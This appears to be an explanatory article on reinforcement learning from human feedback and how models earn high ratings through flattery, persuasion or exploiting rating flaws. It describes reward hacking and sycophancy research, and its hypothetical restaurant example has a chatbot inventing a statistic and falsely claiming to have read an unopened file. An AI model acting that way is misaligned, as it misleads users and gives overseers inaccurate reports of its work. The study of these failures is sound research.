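# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how models earn high ratings without producing valuable content

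## How does a model learn from human ratings?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for outputs such as poems or advice, where nobody can write down a rule for what is good but most readers can say which of two they prefer. They collect many such preferences, use them to build a numerical score, and train the model to produce outputs with high scores. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI named RLHF as the method behind ChatGPT in 2022, and the large developers have used it in some form ever since.

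Training rewards the model for content that raters score highly. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, which is content that is valuable to the person who asked for it. The two usually overlap, but an answer can also score highly because it pleased or convinced the rater, or because of a flaw in how people give scores or how computers process them.

### Origins

The modern version began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips, and picked the better clip in each pair, which took them three to five seconds on average. Software fitted a reward function to those choices while the agent learned to increase that reward.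 People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a language model, only to predict the next piece of text. They called the new model InstructGPT. Their raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the models were the same size, and even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. InstructGPT also made things up less often on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text (21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3). So human ratings can carry a good deal of information about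 quality.

### From demonstrations to a reward

A freshly trained language model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one large model in Lambert's example supplies the right name, then goes on about the governor of Florida and the Gregorian calendar. *Supervised fine-tuning* fixes this by training the model to imitate good answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the answers used in this step, which covered about 13,000 prompts. In this field, a policy is the model seen as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The fine-tuned model is called the *base policy* because the training on ratings starts from it.

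Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts and showed raters four to nine answers to each, so one ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of answers. Consumer products gather ratings more cheaply by showing two answers side by side or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. From here on, *upvote* means any favourable rating, such as a thumbs-up or a win in a comparison.

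An upvote in a comparison means only that the rater preferred that answer to the others shown. All of the answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out in the chapter on preference data, but the pair still goes into the training set.

The ratings then serve to train a second model, the *reward model*. It is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the *learned reward*. To connect these numbers to people's choices, developers use a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

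$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the learned rewards for two responses are 1.5 and 1.0. The formula converts the difference of 0.5 into a 62% chance that the first response wins a comparison. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Training starts with a record of which responses won and adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit that record as closely as possible.

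Only the gap between the two rewards affects the predicted preference. Rewards of 101.5 and 101.0 would also give 62%, so the learned reward has no natural zero and no level that means "good" or "true". It also leaves out some of what the rater knew. Lambert notes that some early projects had raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

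Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning uses it in place of human raters. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues repeated this cycle on 31,000 prompts. In this standard set-up, the episode ends with the response, so the reward does not depend on what the reader does with the answer or how it turns out.

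A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimisation*, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the preference pairs. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components, so most of what follows also applies to it.

### How hard to push

Developers do not simply tell the algorithm to get the highest reward it can. They add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the training looks for the policy π that maximises, for each prompt,

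$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{reward}] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The calculation divides a response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and averages the result over all the responses the new policy writes. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy keeps writing responses that the base policy would almost never have written.

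The developer sets the *optimisation pressure* through the number β, and a larger β makes the penalty count less. Suppose the earlier responses with rewards 1.5 and 1.0 are the only two possible, and the base policy gives each of them half the time. Its average reward is 1.25 and its penalty is zero. A policy that gives the better-scored response nine times in ten has an average reward of 1.45 and a divergence of about 0.37. At β = 1 its total is 1.08, which is worse than the base policy's 1.25. At β = 4 the penalty shrinks to 0.09 and the total rises to 1.36, so the new policy is now better than the base policy, although the raters' opinions have not changed.

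The formula above divides the KL term by β, but Ouyang and colleagues, Lambert and many others multiply the term by β. In their papers, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Training penalises departures from the base policy because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text people rated. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model by finding odd responses that score well but that no rater would have liked. However, the penalty discourages every departure, whether it improves the response or only exploits the reward model.

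A developer can also optimize for the reward model's score without any reinforcement learning. In *best-of-N* sampling, the base policy stays unchanged and writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. Lambert says that chat products often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, where the company uses more computing power on each question. N controls how strong the optimization is, as β does in training. Suppose one response in twenty contains some feature that the reward model scores above everything else. A single draw shows that feature 5% of the time, and best-of-16 shows it 56% of the time, whether or not the feature makes the response better.

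### Value, rating and reward

Three quantities are now in play, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them.

- *Considered value* is the worth a person would assign to a response after learning the relevant facts and seeing what followed from it.
- The *human rating* records approval, the favourable judgement that a rater gives at the moment of rating.
- The *learned reward* is the reward model's prediction of how people would rate the response.

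Developers care about considered value. The optimisation only ever touches the learned reward.

A rating may not reflect how valuable an answer is. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, gets a confident, friendly and wrong "yes", and clicks thumbs-up. The software correctly records the approval, but the person didn't know the answer was wrong. The reward model's scores may also not match what raters value. If raters often chose longer answers because those happened to contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Padding then earns a reward that the raters might not have given.

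The gap between rating and reward is the easier one to measure, because a developer can hold back some comparisons from training and test how well the reward model predicts them. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, their reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had trained on about 72% of the time, and those of new raters about 70% of the time. The raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so on ordinary responses the reward models did roughly as well as another rater would have.

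The 72% figure describes responses like those in the data, but training then moves the policy towards responses with unusually high scores, where nobody has checked the reward model. This is one reason to keep collecting ratings during training. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The figure also doesn't measure whether responses are valuable. If raters share a mistake, they will agree with one another and the reward model will predict their ratings well, so the developer's metrics will all look fine despite the mistake.

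Random rating errors matter less than biases that raters share, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues built their reward model on the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, and it still learned useful rewards. But if raters tend to favour responses that agree with the user, Shapira and colleagues argue, the learned reward will favour agreement too, and more ratings from the same people will only make it match that preference more closely.

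### Who does the rating

The size of the gap between a response's value and its rating depends a great deal on who rates it. *Annotator feedback* comes from people paid to judge responses, usually to prompts they did not write for their own needs. *User feedback* comes from the people who asked the question and are affected by the answer.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Such annotators can be careful and consistent, but they don't know the situation behind a prompt. They had to guess what a stranger wanted from the text alone, skipping the cases where they could not tell, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses may differ from what the person intended. Annotators also don't need the answer themselves. Their job is to follow instructions, which reflect someone's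 choice of priorities. The contractors were told to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this process aligns the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves.

Users know why they asked a question, and if the recipe fails or the code crashes, they find out, sometimes soon enough to click thumbs-down. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to check it, and they have no rating instructions or time set aside for research. They may also want reassurance, or to be told they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days, says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that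 user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

Some annotators fall in between, because they write their own prompts and hold a conversation with the model before rating it. Lambert relays an open question, inspired by the InstructGPT researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies. The risk is *sycophancy*, where the model endorses or flatters the user's view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Splitting the roles might help, but it makes long conversations impractical to rate, since somebody has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

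### What human ratings do now

In 2022, RLHF was nearly all of the training a language model received after its initial training. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert calls it "just one piece of post-training". The main addition is reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the response, such as by running the code or comparing a sum with the known answer. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then, in a small run with verifiable rewards, on some 10,000 prompts. For R1, by contrast, DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and used reward models for general preferences only in a final stage that mixed both kinds of reward. Several 2026 recipes use extensive reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each domain, then merge the specialists' skills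 into one model.

None of this gives developers a program that can check whether advice is wise or an explanation is clear. To judge tone, style and the many requests without a right answer, they still need some measure of what people prefer. OpenAI says it trains its models on a weighted mix of signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written specification of how the models should behave, and whether users like them. The weights affect how the model behaves, and even a minor signal can matter.

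Preferences can also come from another model, an approach called *AI feedback*. The model often rates responses against a written text. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a model compare responses using a list of principles, and developers now also write *rubrics*, which are checklists for a single prompt. Much of the appeal is the lower price. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

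Developers still use human preference data, and Lambert reports that companies often regard it as a major technical advantage. His rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI ratings have low noise and high bias. "Low" is surely relative here, since the same book warns that human raters favor flattery, wordiness and whatever comes at the start of an answer. The proportions of human and AI preference data behind the latest models are not public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

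## What separates content people value from content that pleases, persuades or exploits the rating?

A response can earn a high rating in three ways. It can deserve the rating because people would value it on careful consideration. It can win real approval by entertaining, flattering or convincing the rater, whatever its value turns out to be. Or it can benefit from a defect in how people give feedback or how software records and models that feedback, which is called *channel exploitation*.

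Flattery and channel exploitation are easy to confuse. A flattered rater has read the response and likes it, so the rating accurately records their approval. In channel exploitation, the rating no longer reflects the work. The rater may be approving something the model never did, or the reward model may be giving padding a high score.

One response can do all of this at once, since a useful answer may also be funny and contain a made-up source. It therefore helps to ask how the rating would hold up under different conditions:

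1. Would the rating survive the facts and the outcome?
2. Would it survive telling the rater how the response secured it?
3. Would it survive another rater, or a full record of what the model did?

A response with considered value should pass all three tests. Flattery and empty persuasion tend to fail once the rater learns the facts or how the response won them over. Channel exploitation tends to fail when somebody checks the record.

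These tests can mislead when luck or taste affects the rating. Good advice is sometimes followed by a loss through bad luck, so the rater has to judge the advice rather than the outcome. Raters may also disagree only because their tastes differ, as when one loves a poem and another finds it dull. A second rater's disagreement is evidence of exploitation only if that rater could see something the first could not.

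In at least one experiment, immediate and later ratings favoured different models. *RLHS* (2025) compared a model trained by ordinary RLHF with one trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. The ordinary model did better on immediate satisfaction, while the other did better on hindsight ratings, true utility and regret. Language models supplied the training feedback, so the gap may be larger or smaller among real customers. A plausible reason for such a gap, given in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), is that developers collect feedback during the interaction, so training favours whatever correlates with immediate approval.

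### Four answers about a restaurant

Suppose someone has £20,000 in savings and asks a chatbot whether to invest it in a friend's new restaurant. She attaches the friend's accounts, but the file fails to open. The chatbot might give any of four answers.

- The candid answer tells her that the file did not open and asks for it again. It warns that she could lose everything, asks how she would get her money out, and suggests investing only what she can afford to lose.
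- The witty answer jokes about free desserts for life, praises her loyalty and tells her to trust her instincts.
- The invented-statistic answer tells her to go ahead because 83% of restaurants funded by friends make a profit in their first year. The model made that number up.
- The unread-accounts answer claims that the model has gone through the accounts and that the cash flow looks healthy.

Suppose she follows whichever answer she gets, and the restaurant closes within the year. The ratings below are out of ten and were invented for illustration.

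| Answer | On the day | A year later, knowing only the outcome | A year later, knowing the facts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Witty | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Invented statistic | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Unread accounts | 9 | 5 | 1 |

On the day, she rates the candid answer lowest because it left her with work to do and spoiled the mood, while the other three gave her a decision. A reward model trained on many ratings like these would learn to score candid answers below all three alternatives.

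Knowing the outcome only partly corrects her ratings. After the restaurant closes, she may decide that she was unlucky to be in the other 17%, or that nobody could have seen trouble coming in such healthy accounts. Both answers keep a middling score until she learns that the statistic was made up and the file was never opened. If the restaurant had thrived, she might have given both a nine, even though the statistic would still have been made up, and complained that the candid answer had kept her from investing more.

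The rater would probably not mind learning that the jokes were there to cheer her up, but she would mind learning that the witty answer left out the risks to keep things cheerful. Another rater who saw only the chat would find the same confident summary of the unread accounts and might also give it a nine. To catch the problem, somebody has to check the log of what the software did with the file.

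### Cases near the borders

Sometimes the user wants entertainment. If someone asks for a limerick about their cat and laughs, the rating passes every test, including telling them that the model wrote the limerick to get a laugh. In an appendix on style, Lambert points out that retelling old stories can produce new bestsellers, and argues that if RLHF makes language models more fun, "that is delivered value". This seems right for the limerick, but in the restaurant case the user wanted help with a decision, and her enjoyment of the jokes is weak evidence that she got it.

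Persuasion isn't a fault either. The candid answer may well persuade her to keep most of her savings in the bank by pointing out that she would have no way to get her money back. If she learns that this point changed her mind, she has no reason to lower her rating, because it was a good reason to change her mind. But an answer can also mislead her when every sentence in it is true. It could list five real restaurants that made their backers rich and leave out the ones that closed. She would lower her rating if she learned about the omission.

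Fabricated evidence lies on the border between persuasion and exploitation. The invented statistic persuades the rater, in that it changes what she believes, but it works only because she doesn't check it. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on what she could reasonably have found out. The statistic is a claim about the world, so with half an hour and a search engine she could discover that it has no source, but if she has only forty seconds, that fact is practically as hidden from her as the failed file. The claim to have read the accounts is about the model's own conduct, and research into restaurants wouldn't expose it, so it is clearly channel exploitation.

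### Reward hacking

Researchers often call all of these failures *reward hacking*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the term, which applies when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their examples include a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups, and universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective.

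To make this precise, they compare policies. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) the same under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are hackable if some change to the policy improves one score and worsens the other. If no such change exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true score. The day's ratings and the fully informed ratings in the restaurant table are hackable, because switching from the candid answer to the unread-accounts answer raises the day's rating and lowers the fully informed one.

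A reward that omits part of what someone values can favor the worse outcome. Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A robot rewarded only for the attic will prefer cleaning it to cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth twice as much to the owner. Rewarding the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Ranking plans by this reward never reverses the owner's order for any two of them, although one ranking may have ties that the other doesn't.

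That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The owner values them at 0.6 and 1, but the proxy gives them 0.6 and 0, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that once the set of policies includes all the random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value and is therefore useless. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness.

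Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies differ in more than one direction in how often they take each action in each situation. RLHF can change a policy's probabilities by tiny amounts, so the discouraging result seems to fit RLHF better.

But the theorem doesn't show that training will exploit every hackable proxy. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and give the example of a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change. The proxy would undervalue that policy, but there is no need to worry that the robot will find it. They also cite an experiment by Pan and others, who built proxies by hand for nine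 settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and others (2024). It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, which in RLHF would naturally be the base policy. It defines hacking as when the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A chatbot that flatters people more than its base policy did, but is still more valuable to them overall, has not hacked its reward by this definition, although its reward is hackable by the stricter one. People who disagree about whether RLHF "causes reward hacking" may be using different definitions.

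Both definitions cover only how policies are ranked, regardless of why a ranking is wrong. Flattery, an invented statistic and an unread file can all count as reward hacking, so it is a broader idea than channel exploitation. It also includes reward tampering, where an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. Both definitions assume that a true reward function exists. That is easy to accept for the cleaning robot, but for a person deciding about her savings, somebody has to say what the true reward is.

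### When people disagree with themselves

The true reward is harder to define when someone wants two incompatible things. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

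Their model is about feeds of posts or videos, and it divides the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item, the impulsive self may get hooked, in which case the user carries on automatically. If it doesn't, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while it still wants more.
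- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call "moreishness".

If the user visits at all, the average benefit to the forward-looking self and the average number of items consumed are

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

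The left-hand fraction in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The right-hand fraction covers the time after that, when the user stays hooked but gets nothing from the content and loses W with every item.

If v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a user whose content has no moreishness watches 5 items on average and gains 2.5. As the platform makes the content more moreish but no better, the average visit grows to 7.5 items and the benefit falls to zero by the time p reaches about 0.71. If p rises slightly further, the user stops visiting, and engagement drops from its maximum to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the content with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

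The platform could also have reached 7.5 items by making content that people want to watch for longer, with q at about 0.87 and p still at zero. The benefit would then have risen to 3.75. Both changes produce the same average visit length, so the platform cannot tell from that figure which kind of content it is serving. This problem arises even though the model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy.

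Moreishness isn't always harmful. In another example, moreish items are also more enjoyable. If that link is strong enough, making content more moreish increases both engagement and benefit at first, but eventually the two stop rising together.

This model describes time spent on a feed. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than watching another video, so the formulas don't apply directly to RLHF. But in both cases, it is hard to work out what a person wants from what they do in the moment. The witty restaurant answer may well be like the chips, appealing in the moment but not what the person wants on reflection.

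### Values that a response can change

In the two-selves model, the forward-looking self is fixed, and the test is whether the content serves it. But a conversation can change what a person believes and cares about, including the standards they will later use to judge it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

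They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince the person that a forest full of endangered species is degraded scrubland. It could describe the forest accurately but pressure the person into believing that economic needs should come before nature. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't express what the person thinks.

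Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deeper guiding principles that hold across situations, as opposed to passing preferences. They believe that each person has to discover these for themselves. An AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if the intentions are good. They accept some deference, since adults sometimes choose to let someone else take the lead. They are concerned about deference that leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with the person's own values.

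This complicates the test of facts and outcomes. Suppose the witty answer persuades the user that loyalty to friends matters more than financial security. A year later, with her savings gone and all the facts in front of her, she may still give it a nine. Her rating would be the same whether the answer helped her see what she had always cared about or planted the idea. Telling her how the answer influenced her may help, but it won't always show which happened, because people are often unsure where their values came from.

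The study doesn't establish how common this is. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users had acted on false beliefs or sent messages they later disowned, but detected no case of a user clearly adopting value judgements that weren't their own. They caution that their method depends on people noticing the change and mentioning it in the same conversation.

### The charge of paternalism

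One might object that if a user read the witty answer, liked it and clicked thumbs-up, nobody else has the authority to say she didn't really value it. According to this objection, the only solid evidence of what people value is what they choose, which economists call their *revealed preferences*, and talk of "considered" value lets developers substitute their own opinions for the user's and present them as what she really values.

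The objection is serious. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the party guest could simply have two inconsistent sets of preferences. They choose to treat the long-run self's preferences as the real ones, but the mathematics doesn't require that choice. The restaurant investor may also be glad she backed her friend, even though she lost the money. A developer who trains a chatbot to talk people out of such investments would be imposing a view about what money is for.

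One reply is to use regret as the test. The person calling the choice a mistake is the one who made it, so no outsider has to overrule her. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Regret is useful evidence, but it is unreliable. People regret sensible decisions that turned out badly, and they don't regret acting on a false belief if they still hold it. Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs endorsed by the chatbot went on believing them.

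The other reply appeals to informed preference. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, with considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Its example is people who complain about outrage online but still engage with it. This reply is strong in the restaurant investor's case. She trusted the statistic because she believed it was real, so her thumbs-up can't show that she values invented statistics. We can reach that conclusion without judging how she should spend her money.

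Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) makes a more general case against relying on choices alone. He distinguishes between aligning AI with people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, all of which can conflict. He argues that what people do or already believe can't settle what they ought to do, because they may be mistaken. He also insists that somebody has to decide which data and whose judgement to learn from. This is a problem for the informed-preference reply too, because nobody can observe what the investor would have chosen with full information. A developer has to estimate it, and the estimate may reflect the developer's own values.

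The safest way to avoid paternalism is to give people the information and let them choose. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) lists conditions under which helping someone becomes unjustified paternalism. These include misjudging the person's goals, overriding their informed and considered choice, and acting on their behalf when it was possible to inform them instead. The candid answer avoids all of these by telling her about the risks, asking about her situation and leaving the decision to her. A chatbot that refused to discuss the investment, or exaggerated the danger to scare her off, would be much easier to accuse of paternalism.

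People who know all the facts and still struggle with themselves, like the party guest with the chips, are a harder case because they don't lack information. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes learning people's preferences about their own preferences, including which changes they would welcome. Someone might want a music service to teach them to enjoy jazz but not want a news service to make them angrier. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at whether users voluntarily turn on reminders to take a break. If more people do so as a platform increases engagement, its content is probably becoming more moreish at their expense. This evidence also comes from people's choices, so a defender of revealed preferences has no obvious reason to reject it.

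If someone knows that an answer is flattering them, has seen where such answers lead and still wants more, their preference gives a developer no grounds for saying that they don't value such answers. The developer may have other reasons to refuse, such as harm to third parties.

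## Why can a convincing answer outscore a true one?

A rater has to look something up, redo the working or already know the subject to find out whether an answer is correct. Seeing whether it looks correct takes only a few seconds, so raters often go by signs such as a confident tone, exact figures and technical vocabulary. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that crowdworkers look for shortcuts, so they are more likely to judge an answer on its fluency than on its facts, which take more effort to check.

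Judging answers by signs of correctness is reasonable as long as those signs tend to accompany correct answers. A person who quotes an exact figure has usually looked it up, but a language model can write an exact figure as easily as "I don't know". Suppose half of all answers are correct, and that exact figures appear in 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. An answer with figures is then correct two times in three, so a rater who favours figures will do better than chance. If the model starts putting figures in 80% of its wrong answers too, an answer with figures is correct only half the time, the same as any other. A rater who doesn't notice the change will keep rewarding figures.

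### How much checking does honesty need?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can claim a desk as a tax expense, and the model assigns a 60% probability to yes. It could answer "yes" or "I think so, but I'm not certain". The confident answer scores 0 if the rater checks it and finds it wrong, and 1 otherwise. The hedged answer always scores 0.7, because it is less satisfying but can't be shown to be wrong.

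If raters check 20% of answers, the confident answer scores 0 only when it is wrong (40% of the time) and somebody checks it (20% of the time). That happens 8% of the time, so its average score is 0.92, compared with 0.7 for hedging. If raters checked everything, the confident answer would average only 0.6, less than hedging. The two average the same score when raters check 75% of answers.

More generally, let p be the chance that the answer is correct, c the share of answers that raters check, and h the score for hedging. The confident answer loses its point only when it is both wrong and checked, so

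$$\text{average score for confidence} = 1 - c(1-p)$$

Hedging wins when this is less than h, which means

$$c > \frac{1-h}{1-p}$$

With h still at 0.7, the amount of checking needed depends on how likely the answer is to be correct:

| Chance that the answer is correct | Share of answers raters must check for hedging to win |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 30% |
| 30% | more than 43% |
| 50% | more than 60% |
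| 60% | more than 75% |
| 70% or higher | hedging never wins |

The answer in the top row is certain to be false, but it still scores higher than an honest expression of doubt if raters check fewer than 30% of answers. As the answer becomes more likely to be correct, raters must check more often for the expression of doubt to score higher, even though they have less reason to suspect a mistake.

The formula assumes that a check always finds the error. If raters miss half of the errors in the answers they check, a model that is 60% sure should never hedge, even if they check every answer. The result depends on the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that raters approve as correct. This rate is 80% in the original example, and it would have to fall below 25% for hedging to score higher.

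Raters could also make hedging score higher than confident guessing without checking more answers. If they check 20% of answers, they would have to score a hedged answer above 0.92 or score a confident error below −2.75 instead of 0. Comparisons make such a severe penalty difficult, because a comparison records the same loss whether the answer contained a small slip or a dangerous fabrication.

Raters have good reasons to check very little. If a rating takes one minute and a check takes ten more, someone who is paid per answer earns eleven times as much per hour by never checking. Checks also find fewer errors as models improve. When 60% of answers are correct, 40% of checks find an error, but when 95% are correct, only 5% do.

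Under these conditions, a confident guess scores highest whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone.

### Signs that raters reward

Hosking and colleagues measured how much different kinds of error affect people's ratings. They gathered 900 product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, while another gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the information in the request lowered it much less.

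In another experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, especially in assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written without tone instructions, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

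Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is weaker evidence than the error reports, because better answers may simply sound more assertive, although the researchers acknowledge that their own checks may be biased. They also found that the link between assertiveness and quality varied between models, so a developer may be able to build a model that earns high ratings while sounding less assertive.

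Raters also tend to reward agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful chatbots. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response. The model correctly predicted 71% of the choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

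Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors that raters would prefer a response, but no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Truthfulness also improved a response's chances.

Because this analysis only finds correlations, Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access compared a reply that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. The researchers had chosen each false reply as the best of 4,096 drafts, according to a reward model, so it was probably more convincing than a typical sycophantic answer. The crowdworkers usually preferred the true reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those to which the chatbot Claude 2 gave a higher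 chance of being true.

These raters probably made mistakes because they couldn't tell which reply was true. They were judging a stranger's conversation and did not necessarily share the misconception, so they are unlikely to have chosen a reply because it told them they were right. Collecting more ratings from people in the same position would not correct these mistakes.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It scored the false reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers then had the reward model pick the best of 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, all generated by a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75% of the winning replies were sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always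 ranked truthful replies first would have reduced that to about 25%, so for roughly half of these misconceptions the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" found sycophancy in all five of the chatbots it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

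*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests a narrower role for raters. It reexamined the same Anthropic data and two other comparison datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the strongest preferences for agreement were often in cases where agreement was warranted. The pressure to agree varied with the subject, the user's openness to correction and the raters' instructions. If users are usually right, agreement is a reasonable sign of a correct answer, and the harm comes mainly when they are wrong.

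### Signs that reward models favour

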